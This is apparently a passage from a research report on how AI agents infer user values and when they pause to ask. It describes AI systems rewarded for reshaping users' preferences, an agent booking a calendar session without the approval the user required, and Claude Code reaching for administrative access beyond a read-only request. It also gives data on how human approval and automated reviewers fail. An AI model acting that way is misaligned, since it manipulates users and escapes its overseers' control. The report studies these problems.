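Psychologists call such preferences constructed. Making a choice can also change later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, although the evidence is disputed. Similarly, the traveller could be ranking price and comfort for the first time when she says "yes" to "price over comfort", and she may then try to be consistent with that answer.

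Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that an opinion isn't real if a trick can reverse it. They note that by that standard, about half of Swedes would have no opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day. A more moderate reading is that people have many relevant memories and reasons, and a question influences which ones they use. On this view, checking an inferred value with a user could give a misleading answer about how she weighs price against comfort, if she has rarely compared them, but quite a reliable one about whether she would leave her children alone overnight.

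Questions can influence what people do as well as what they say. In research published by the psychologist Steven Sherman in 1980, callers asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Nearly half said they would. When another caller later made the request, about 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction. The predictions greatly overestimated how many people would otherwise have agreed, but making a prediction led more people to agree, so the predictions became more accurate. Most such effects are smaller, and a 2016 meta-analysis by Wilding and colleagues found that asking people about a behaviour has a small average effect on it.

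Telling users what they value goes further than asking them, because it supplies the answer. Miller, Brickman and Bolen tested something similar in 1975. Schoolchildren whose teachers told them that they were tidy went on to litter less than those whose teachers told them that they ought to be. Adults may be less willing to accept an app's description of their character, but those who find its profiles uncannily accurate could be more open to it.

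### An inference that makes itself true

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that price accounts for 40% of the traveller's decisions and the program wrongly infers 70%. Each time she reads that she puts price first, she moves a tenth of the way from her current weight towards the program's figure. After n such statements, the remaining gap is

30 × 0.9ⁿ percentage points

After ten statements, the gap is about 10 points, and price accounts for nearly 60% of her decisions. The program's inference has become more accurate even though the program has learned nothing about her. A researcher who compared the inference only with her latest bookings would conclude that the checks had worked.

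Tsoi and colleagues describe how an agent could come to do this on purpose. In their model, the agent's reward has two parts:

reward = (r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a))

Here e is the state of the task, a is the agent's action, and p is the person's inner state, which the agent can only estimate. The first part rewards progress on the task, and the second rewards the person's satisfaction. Since the agent's actions also change p, the agent can increase its reward by changing the person instead of serving her better. Tsoi and colleagues call this danger "influential inseparability" because it comes with any ability to influence someone for the better.

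Their p stands for trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction, so applying the argument to values extends it. Their evidence is also preliminary. Students followed instructions to steer a robot competently or incompetently, and observers who didn't know the instructions could usually tell which (a correlation of 0.69). This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of the robot, but not that it affects what they care about.

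Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model preferences as a reward function that can change in response to the AI system's actions. They show that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences. Training a system to look only a short way ahead reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

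It is also unclear whether the system should serve the traveller's earlier or later preferences. If it serves her later ones, it can succeed by making her easier to please. If it serves only her earlier ones, it will keep booking trips that involve waiting in departure halls after she has sensibly decided that she is too old for them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious.

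Tsoi and colleagues argue that modelling influence openly at least makes safeguards possible, such as a limit on how fast an agent may change a person's trust. As a simpler safeguard, a value-inferring program could record when it first told the user about an inferred value and give later bookings less weight as evidence for that value, since its own statement may have influenced them.

### When a changed value is an improvement

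A system that never changed anyone's mind would never help anyone reflect. If the program tells the traveller that she has put price first all year, saving £140 and spending four nights in departure halls, she may decide that her priorities were wrong. The program would then have changed her values, or at least how she ranks them, but few people would call this manipulation. Liscio and colleagues want software to encourage this kind of reflection.

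Hall and colleagues similarly defend their participants, suggesting that someone who can argue for either side of a complicated conflict may be more open-minded than someone who notices every reversal at once. That may be true of people in general, but it doesn't justify the particular changes in these experiments. Which opinions were reversed depended on a glued slip of paper or a tablet's random choice, so the direction of the change had nothing to do with the merits of the issue.

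This suggests a way to distinguish reflection from influence. If a conversation helps people reflect, the values they settle on should depend on their own reasons and on facts they can check, not on which statement the system showed them first. The company with two versions of its question could ask both groups again a week later, using neutral wording. If people who had seen "price over comfort" still put price first more often than those who had seen the opposite, the check would have changed some of the values it was supposed to measure.

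The company could also tell users afterwards that it had chosen the wording at random and ask whether they stand by their answers. The traveller who changed her mind about departure halls would probably keep her new view, because she can still count the four nights. A user who had only gone along with the wording would have no such reason to keep their answer.

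## Experiments on how often an agent should stop and ask

Researchers who study when agents should interrupt people have mostly tested questions about facts and preferences, so their results apply only partly to values. A travel program that asks "Which date?" is requesting a fact, one that asks "Aisle or window?" is requesting a preference, and one that asks "Does price matter more to you than comfort?" is checking a value. The researchers also haven't measured how quickly people's answers get worse as the number of questions grows, and that rate determined the best number of checks in the earlier made-up example.

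### Rules for when to ask

The simplest approach is a fixed rule, such as always asking before a payment. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 agents that operate websites and apps, and listed permission for high-impact actions among the controls to consider. A fixed rule is predictable, but it doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to be wrong.

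In a 2010 experiment by Maya Cakmak, Crystal Chao and Andrea Thomaz, 24 people taught simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. The robot learned better when it could ask questions, but people found it annoying when it asked one on every turn. In other versions, Simon asked only under certain conditions or when the teacher invited a question.

An agent can instead ask when it is uncertain, as Horvitz's LookOut did. Under the value-of-information rule, it also considers how much depends on the answer. But an agent can be certain that it is following a request and still make a choice the user would want to make herself. If three flavours of sparkling water share the lowest price, any of them is "the cheapest", so an agent that looks only for possible errors has no reason to ask. It also has to look for choices that the request leaves open. It could also learn from a user's reactions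 how much interruption she will tolerate.

### When to check a long task

LookOut decided about one action at a time, but a task such as filling a shopping cart takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for scheduling checks in such tasks. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps.

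The method places checks where they minimize the expected time that all this takes. In simplified form, the expected time for one stretch of work is

time to check + P(error) × (time to find the error + time to redo the work)

The full calculation considers every step at which the first error could occur and every possible place for the next check.

One of the tasks had eight shopping steps. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the agent would get each step right 87.5% of the time, which gives it a 34% chance of getting all eight right. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 8, the check after step 4 only adds time.

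In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished in 229 seconds on average with scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Of the 48, 39 preferred the scheduled checks. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

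The real saving is probably smaller, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error, while at the assumed accuracy about a third of runs would contain none. Extra checks in those error-free runs would only add time.

The method also assumes that users can tell right results from wrong ones. In the study with eight people, an agent sometimes booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections. It wasn't clear whether this was a mistake, because that depends on whether the user cares more about price or convenience. More checks wouldn't settle it unless the agent also told the user which of the two it had prioritized.

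### Pausing at a choice

Morae is a web agent for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily check which options an agent passed over. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first ran a week-long field study in which four people gave an existing agent 638 commands. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but finished only 189 of them correctly. In another 182, the command left a choice open and the agent made it without asking. In 107 of these cases, the user had omitted details such as a travel date or used a vague term such as "best chocolate". In the other 75, several options fitted the command equally well.

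Suppose a user asks Morae for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Morae first works out which steps it must take before it can tell whether the user has a choice to make. Here it must search for the product and sort by price, because if it paused on the shop's home page, the user would have nothing to choose from.

At each step, GPT-4o, a model several generations behind current ones, generates questions about the command and the page, then answers them. The questions cover whether details are missing, whether a term is vague and whether several products tie. The model answers each question yes or no, or labels it unanswerable or unimportant.

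If any answer is yes, Morae checks whether it has enough information for the user to make an informed choice. If not, it collects details such as flavours and ratings. It then pauses, presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader, and continues with whatever the user selects. If every answer is no, it continues without pausing.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. They compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent, and with a simpler version of Morae that had only an instruction to pause when the user's preferences were unclear.

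| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Share of pauses that were correct | Share of needed pauses made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Morae did better than Operator on tasks that needed a pause but worse on the others. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. In everyday use that share would probably be higher, because only about a third of the feasible commands in the field study called for a pause.

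Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and a basic agent on shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the basic agent. Tasks took 129 seconds with Morae, 87 with Operator and 56 with the basic agent. All ten still preferred Morae, though some suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

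Morae's users chose from a list instead of confirming a guess, which removes one source of false acceptance. A travel program could similarly show a £62 flight with a stop beside a £90 direct one. The traveller's choice would determine which flight to book without establishing what she values.

### Confirmation style as a preference

An agent could also infer how often a user wants it to ask. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, tested whether language models can do this. They defined 31 settings for how a user likes to work with an agent, such as how often it asks for confirmation and how it handles errors. GPT-4.1 played users who each had one setting and revealed it only through their behaviour. The agents asked for each confirmation through a software tool, as they would to book a ticket, so the researchers could compare the requests with the pattern that suited the user.

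Four models did the tasks under two conditions. In one they had generic instructions. In the other they had a record of an earlier conversation and an instruction to infer the user's preferences from it. The same four models then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the agents matched the user's preferred style. The average rating rose from 3.28 in the first condition to 3.88 in the second. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 32% and Kimi K2 by 4%. Some of the improvement may have come from the instruction to adapt rather than from anything the models learned about the user.

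The human evidence is limited. Five volunteers read and rated 20 of the conversations but did not experience the interruptions themselves. Their average ratings of how well the agent matched the user's style correlated at 0.75 with the models' ratings.

A program can wrongly infer how many questions a user will tolerate, and this mistake is unusually hard to catch. If the traveller dismisses three questions because she is late for a train, the program may conclude that she dislikes questions and stop asking. It then has few chances to discover its mistake. It would do better to tell her what it concluded, for instance by asking, "You skipped my last three questions. Should I ask only before bookings you can't cancel?"

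### Acting without the approval a user asked for

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) measured how trust changes when an agent ignores a user's preference about approval. Thirty people read scenarios mostly adapted from Proactivity-Gym, a set of simulations in which agents offer unrequested help over several days. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to always get confirmation before adding a language class review session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On day 4, it adds one without asking, then reports it. The session fits the user's calendar and covers the right material.

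Participants rated their trust in the agents on a five-point scale at three points in a simulated week. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent stopped following the approval preference, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent started following it. When an agent followed the preference, ignored it and then followed it again, average trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the final action at 4.71.

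The user in the calendar scenario had stated the rule on day 1 and repeated it on day 3, so the agent broke an explicit instruction. People might more easily forgive an agent for wrongly inferring that they wanted fewer questions. Still, the result is a good reason to let explicit instructions about approval override anything the agent infers from dismissed prompts.

Language-model judges were much more forgiving. In the automated tests, Claude Opus 5 acted with the degree of independence the user wanted only 52.4% of the time, yet the judges gave it 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence. Their trust ratings depended more on how well the agents did the work. This casts doubt on *PrefIx*'s ratings of user experience, which rose by 7.6% on average. Its ratings of how well agents matched the preferred style are more credible, because the judges had the correct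 pattern to compare against.

### Questions that miss what matters

An agent can ask often and still not learn what it needs. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), which tested software tasks with a simulated user, a question is useful only if the user can answer it and the information affects whether the task succeeds. When an agent is booking a trip, "Which date?" normally meets both conditions, but a traveller who has never compared price with comfort may be unable to answer "Price or comfort?"

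*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from long tasks, counts a question as unnecessary if the task description already contains the answer. It also flags agents that repeat themselves and those that ask at least three questions for too little improvement.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the agents' questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. A language model played 44 invented users, who put 74 web tasks in their own words and answered the agents' questions. Average task completion across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the reworded requests. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned an omitted requirement.

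Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its completion of the reworded tasks, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. With the original instructions, its completion of tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with new constraints. The scoring may account for some of that fall, since an agent that obeyed the new constraints could fail a check written for the original instruction.

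Asking questions also can't solve the agents' main problem. In 60% of the cases where rewording lowered the score, the agent tried to do what the user asked but did it wrong.

Whether an agent asks at all seems to depend on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, in versions with a vague or missing goal, context or constraint. Each model ran with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for 20,160 runs in total. Unclear goals lowered task completion by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2 points, but reduced the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73 points.

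Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task with full information:

estimated gain = share of runs with a question × (success with full information − success in those runs)

If an agent asks in 30% of runs, succeeds in 10% of those and would succeed in 80% with full information, the estimated gain is 21 points. This is generous because it assumes that users answer completely. Even with that assumption, the estimates suggest that asking would mainly help agents finish tasks and would not prevent most constraint violations. A likely reason is that an agent without a goal gets stuck and has to ask, but one that doesn't know about a restriction can finish the job without asking.

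Values resemble constraints in this respect. The travel program can't book a flight without a date, but it can book a trip with a nine-hour overnight wait at the airport without knowing how the traveller feels about that. A program that asks only when it can't proceed will therefore ask about facts and rarely about values.

### Assuming, undoing and checking afterwards

An agent that states its assumption and continues doesn't make the user wait, but this protects her only if she reads the message in time. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. Users of Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension, left most of its notifications unanswered. None of these experiments directly compared stating an assumption with asking a question.

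The agent can also act in a way that the user can undo. This suits a draft, a shopping cart or a calendar entry, but not a sent email or a nonrefundable ticket. Liang and colleagues' controls include a way to return to an earlier step. But the user has to notice the mistake first, and undoing an action doesn't correct the inference behind it. If the traveller cancels a flight with an overnight wait but the program keeps its inference that she puts price first, it may book a similar flight next month. The program should therefore show her which inference led to the booking, so that she can correct that too.

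*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) argues that people delegate work to save attention, so agents should make finished work easy to check instead of asking people to watch it happen. The system picks out the web pages that an agent's answer depends on, reopens them with the same searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. For example, a user who wanted an apartment in Detroit can see that the agent searched in Highland Park and fix the location on the page.

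Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for some and a standard interface with source links for the rest. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it.

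HANSEL made checking faster, but it raised confidence much more than accuracy. Participants using it still failed to correct nine of the 28 wrong answers, although they knew that they had to submit correct ones and that a researcher was watching. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some people checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions. A traveller could similarly confirm that the program sorted flights by price without considering whether price was what mattered to her.

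### Fewer questions or more

The best argument for more questions is that people can't object to choices they don't know about, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent asks enough. When Peng and colleagues interviewed their field study participants about tasks with an open choice, the participants had not realised in 95% of the situations that several options were valid. These participants were blind or had low vision, but sighted people who leave an agent to work alone will also miss most of the options it passes over.

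The argument for asking fewer questions is that each one interrupts the user, and the forced questions in *PersonaCUABench* show that asking can bring no benefit. Oh and colleagues' participants were willing to accept correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7% of cases. They accepted help that the agent prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even when they would have to correct it the next morning. Most (64.4%) preferred to wait even when the help needed only ten minutes of review and wouldn't delay anything else.

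Those results concern offers of help, but they suggest that the timing of questions matters too. The travel program can't book without the date, so it has to ask for that straight away. It can usually save a question about price and comfort until after the trip, when the traveller isn't in a hurry and remembers what the cheap flight was like. But if the booking depends on the answer and she can't cancel it, the program has to ask before it books.

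Researchers still don't know how many such questions she would answer carefully, and they can't find out from simulated users. *PersonaCUABench* (Li and colleagues) cites an experiment in which 451 people took the place of simulated customers in an existing benchmark. The simulated customers were more polite and wordier than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Simulated users also don't get tired. Researchers could program one to answer carelessly after the tenth question, but then the result would depend on how quickly they had assumed people tire.

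The studies with people were too short to measure fatigue. Zhou and colleagues' participants supervised seven tasks, Morae's users had one two-hour session, and Oh and colleagues' participants only read about a week of interactions. To measure how fast attention declines, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups different numbers of checks for several weeks, include some false statements and count how many people confirm them. A high approval rate in a commercial agent would not show that users are paying attention, because tired users approve things too.

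## Observations of assistants in public use

OpenAI's shopping agent won't buy a television until the user has approved the purchase with her face or fingerprint. But ChatGPT can infer from old chats that she dislikes crowded bars, and plan her holiday around that without asking whether it's true. Like OpenAI, other large developers give users many ways to approve an action but few ways to check what the system has inferred about them.

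### What ChatGPT remembers and what it shows

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024 as a list of saved statements, such as a teacher's preference for 50-minute lessons. Users could read and delete each one, but OpenAI explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that the memories weren't linked to specific conversations. A user who found a strange entry therefore had no link to the conversation behind it.

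In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes memories from past chats without waiting for a request. A more capable version followed in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced that version, counts "I'm vegetarian" as a preference, but also includes implicit preferences, such as wanting local suggestions because one lives near San Francisco. The process can store both what users say and what it infers about them.

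Users can review the results in a written summary. However, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary can omit minor details, anything "unsuitable for the summary", and information from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list individually. The page doesn't define "unsuitable", so the word could cover trivia or the sort of inference that a user would most want to dispute.

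ChatGPT may also list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or an email that influenced it, and users can open some of these and mark them as irrelevant. This is a kind of evidence link, but it can lead to the evidence without showing the inference. If ChatGPT inferred from a chat about rents that the traveller was short of money, the link would take her to that chat, and she would have to guess what ChatGPT had inferred from it. OpenAI says the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer.

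A user who finds a mistake in the summary can type a correction or, where available, select "Don't mention this again". That option reduces later references to the information but leaves the original source in place. People might select it because a statement is false or because it is true but unwelcome, and Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to keep those two cases separate. Removing a detail completely can take several steps, because it may be stored in a saved memory, a chat, a file and a connected app.

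OpenAI's own example of good memory comes close to stating an inference and proceeding on it. A user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT first lists her "known constraints", including an interest in wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning and a liking for dinners that are "not overly social". It later steers her away from food halls on the first night because she dislikes cramped seating when she eats alone. She can see all of this and object to it, but ChatGPT presents the constraints as settled and doesn't invite a correction. It asks only about two facts, her dates and whether her hotel is fixed.

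The company evaluated how well the new memory carried facts forward, followed preferences and stayed current. One test is whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Such tests take the preference as given, so they can't measure how often dreaming infers the wrong preferences. The help page doesn't give any figures on how many people open the summary, edit it or delete anything.

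Other assistants divide visible from hidden memory differently. According to an April 2026 comparison by the software company Glasp, Claude kept readable files that users could edit, while Gemini kept an automatic profile that users couldn't see. Glasp was promoting its own product, and these features change within months, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the current features.

### Interests inferred for advertising

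Advertising provides an older and larger record of what happens when a company lets people see what it has inferred about them. Facebook has long kept a page for each user that lists their inferred interests. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center directed 963 American adults who used Facebook to their own pages and asked what they thought.

Of these users, 74% hadn't known that Facebook kept such a list. After looking at it, 59% said the categories reflected their interests at least somewhat accurately, and 27% said they did not. About half were uncomfortable that Facebook had compiled the list. Facebook had also given about half the users a political label, which is closer to a value than an interest in camping, and 73% of those users called the label accurate.

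The 74% figure is the most useful one for designers of memory pages. People could already open and edit the list, but most had never heard of the page, so they couldn't have used it to correct a mistake.

Pew asked people to rate the accuracy of the whole list at once, and Forer's experiment with students showed that such overall ratings reveal little about single statements. Sabir, Lafontaine and Das (2022) instead asked 146 people about individual interests from their own Facebook accounts, and participants judged about 29% of them inaccurate. That is a high error rate for statements most people can easily check, such as whether they like camping. Neither study mixed in false interests, so the true error rate could be higher.

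### Values extracted without asking

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on fact. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the values that appeared in each conversation. It found 2,483 distinct values among users and 3,307 in Claude's replies.

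The researchers let the model infer Claude's values from its choices, but to protect users' privacy they counted only values that people had stated. Suppose someone is choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion and writes that she wants the reunion to strengthen the family's bonds. The model would record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even if she had mentioned the difference in cost. Under this rule, the model recorded no human values in 54.9% of the conversations, compared with 1.4% in which it recorded none of Claude's.

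Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but nobody asked the users whether the labels were right. Reviewers could judge only whether the text supported a label. The most common human value, authenticity, appeared in 3.8% of conversations, and Huang and colleagues note that the tasks with the most instances of it were writing marketing content, fiction and career materials. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic has stated a requirement for the advertisement and may not care about authenticity in the rest of their life, so many of the 2,483 labels may not be values in Schwartz's sense.

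This doesn't undermine the study's purpose, which was mainly to map the values that Claude expresses, but it would be a serious problem if an assistant used the same method to profile one person. Claude often responded to a value by expressing the same one, so a system that reread the whole conversation could also mistake the assistant's emphasis for the user's.

### What personal agents confirm before they act

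A wrong inference does more damage when an agent can spend money or write to the user's friends. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

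Purchases have the strictest check. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before authorizing payment with their face or fingerprint. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the company expects users to delegate more over time.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings for apps connected to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, read freely but ask before making changes, take low-risk actions by itself, or take every supported action without asking. Sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see something and buying something can all count as risky. In some cases the approval card has an "Always allow" button, so a user in a hurry can turn off many later approval requests while answering one.

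OpenAI keeps these permissions separate from memory, so a user could require approval for every action and still never see the inference that led a dot to propose it. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, promises that dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television a user bought, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. She would probably welcome the refund, but the dot decides that $300 is worth her attention before it asks her for anything.

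Meta (2026) says that its agent, Muse, similarly checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and shows a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the person for permission when needed. Muse also "remembers what matters to a person" and can act on a detail she mentioned only once. This is helpful if the detail is a friend's nut allergy, but Muse could also treat a passing complaint about an expensive hotel as a lasting preference. Meta describes a way to make Muse forget something, but not a step in which Muse asks whether it has understood a remembered detail correctly.

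In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start approving reflexively, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once a user has authorized them. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* is less specific, stating that some browser tasks may require confirmation. It also states that users who are offline may be unable to stop a scheduled action from doing something they didn't intend.

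### Developers' rules on guessing and asking

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published rules for how their models should interpret what people want. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it, and unstated standards the person might not think to mention even if asked. For instance, a programmer who asks for a bug fix probably wants the rest of the program to work too, and wouldn't expect Claude to switch to another programming language.

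Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a new argument. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can cause long delays, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask without stopping, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

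The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec handles the choice between guessing and asking much as Horvitz did. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of a question, and it can often give a useful answer while stating its assumptions. For tasks the model carries out largely on its own, OpenAI wants the model and the user to share an understanding of which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause.

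The two companies' rules differ mainly in emphasis, with Anthropic writing more about reading the person and OpenAI writing more about what the model should do when it isn't sure. Both sets of rules deal mostly with the task at hand, so an assistant could follow them well in every conversation and still build up a wrong picture of the user over many conversations. The rules also describe only what the developers want, and the agents in *PersonaCUABench* rarely asked about the requirement that a user had left out.

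### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people answer an agent's requests. Its coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

| What users did | How often |
|---|---|
| Approved a request to run a command or take a similar step | 97% of requests |
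| Rejected a plan that Claude presented for approval | 39% of plans |
| Wrote a rule allowing certain shell commands without a request | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Turned requests off, or chose "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with requests turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

An earlier figure, which Techlicious quoted in an article about Muse, was 93%. The increase could mean that Claude's proposals had improved or that people had stopped reading them. The rate alone can't show which, because, leaving aside rejections of harmless commands,

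share rejected = share that deserve rejection × share of those that users catch

Users can have a 97% approval rate because 3% of commands are bad and they reject every one. They can also have that rate when 15% of commands are bad and they catch only one in five, which means they approve 12 bad commands in every hundred.

Turning off approval requests is also ambiguous. jc-aiwiki, summarizing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that the use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which people interrupted Claude also rose over that range, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may therefore have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study itself as reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval was the default,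 so some of the rise may come from people changing the settings to give Claude more independence as they learned what it could do.

Planting a known error shows whether people approve an assistant's proposals because the proposals are good or because they aren't paying attention. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers rejected six that the reviewer missed.

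A false acceptance rate of 86% is much higher than the rate of about half in the choice blindness experiments on opinions. But the two tasks are very different, because a dangerous command is a line of code in a stream of similar lines, whereas a statement about one's values is an ordinary sentence and may be the only one on the screen. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People might be more careful with their own files, although the 97% figure gives little reason to expect this.

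The study also measured how attention declines during a session, which earlier experiments on interruptions were too short to do. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of that drop, because people who approve everything immediately get through more requests. Unless the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared, the late group would contain more of these people. Answering 50 requests to run commands in one sitting is also very different from answering one question about values a week.

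Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it was explaining why it would replace most requests with the automated reviewer. The comparison of catch rates also omits how many harmless commands each side blocked, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review, but the people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

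The automated reviewer blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer caught the mismatch because it could compare the action with the request. It couldn't check "price over comfort" this way if the traveller had never said which she cared about more. Automatic review can therefore replace many questions about safety, but people still need to answer questions about their values themselves.

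The 39% rejection rate for plans is more encouraging. Some rejections are probably ordinary revisions, since sending a plan back is an easy way to add a forgotten detail, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Still, the same people who routinely approve commands read plans closely enough to refuse many of them. A travel program might do better to state its inference in the itinerary ("nine hours overnight in Madrid, because I've put price first") than to interrupt the search with a separate question. Its developers could test this by putting a wrong reason in some itineraries, without booking anything, and counting how many travellers object.
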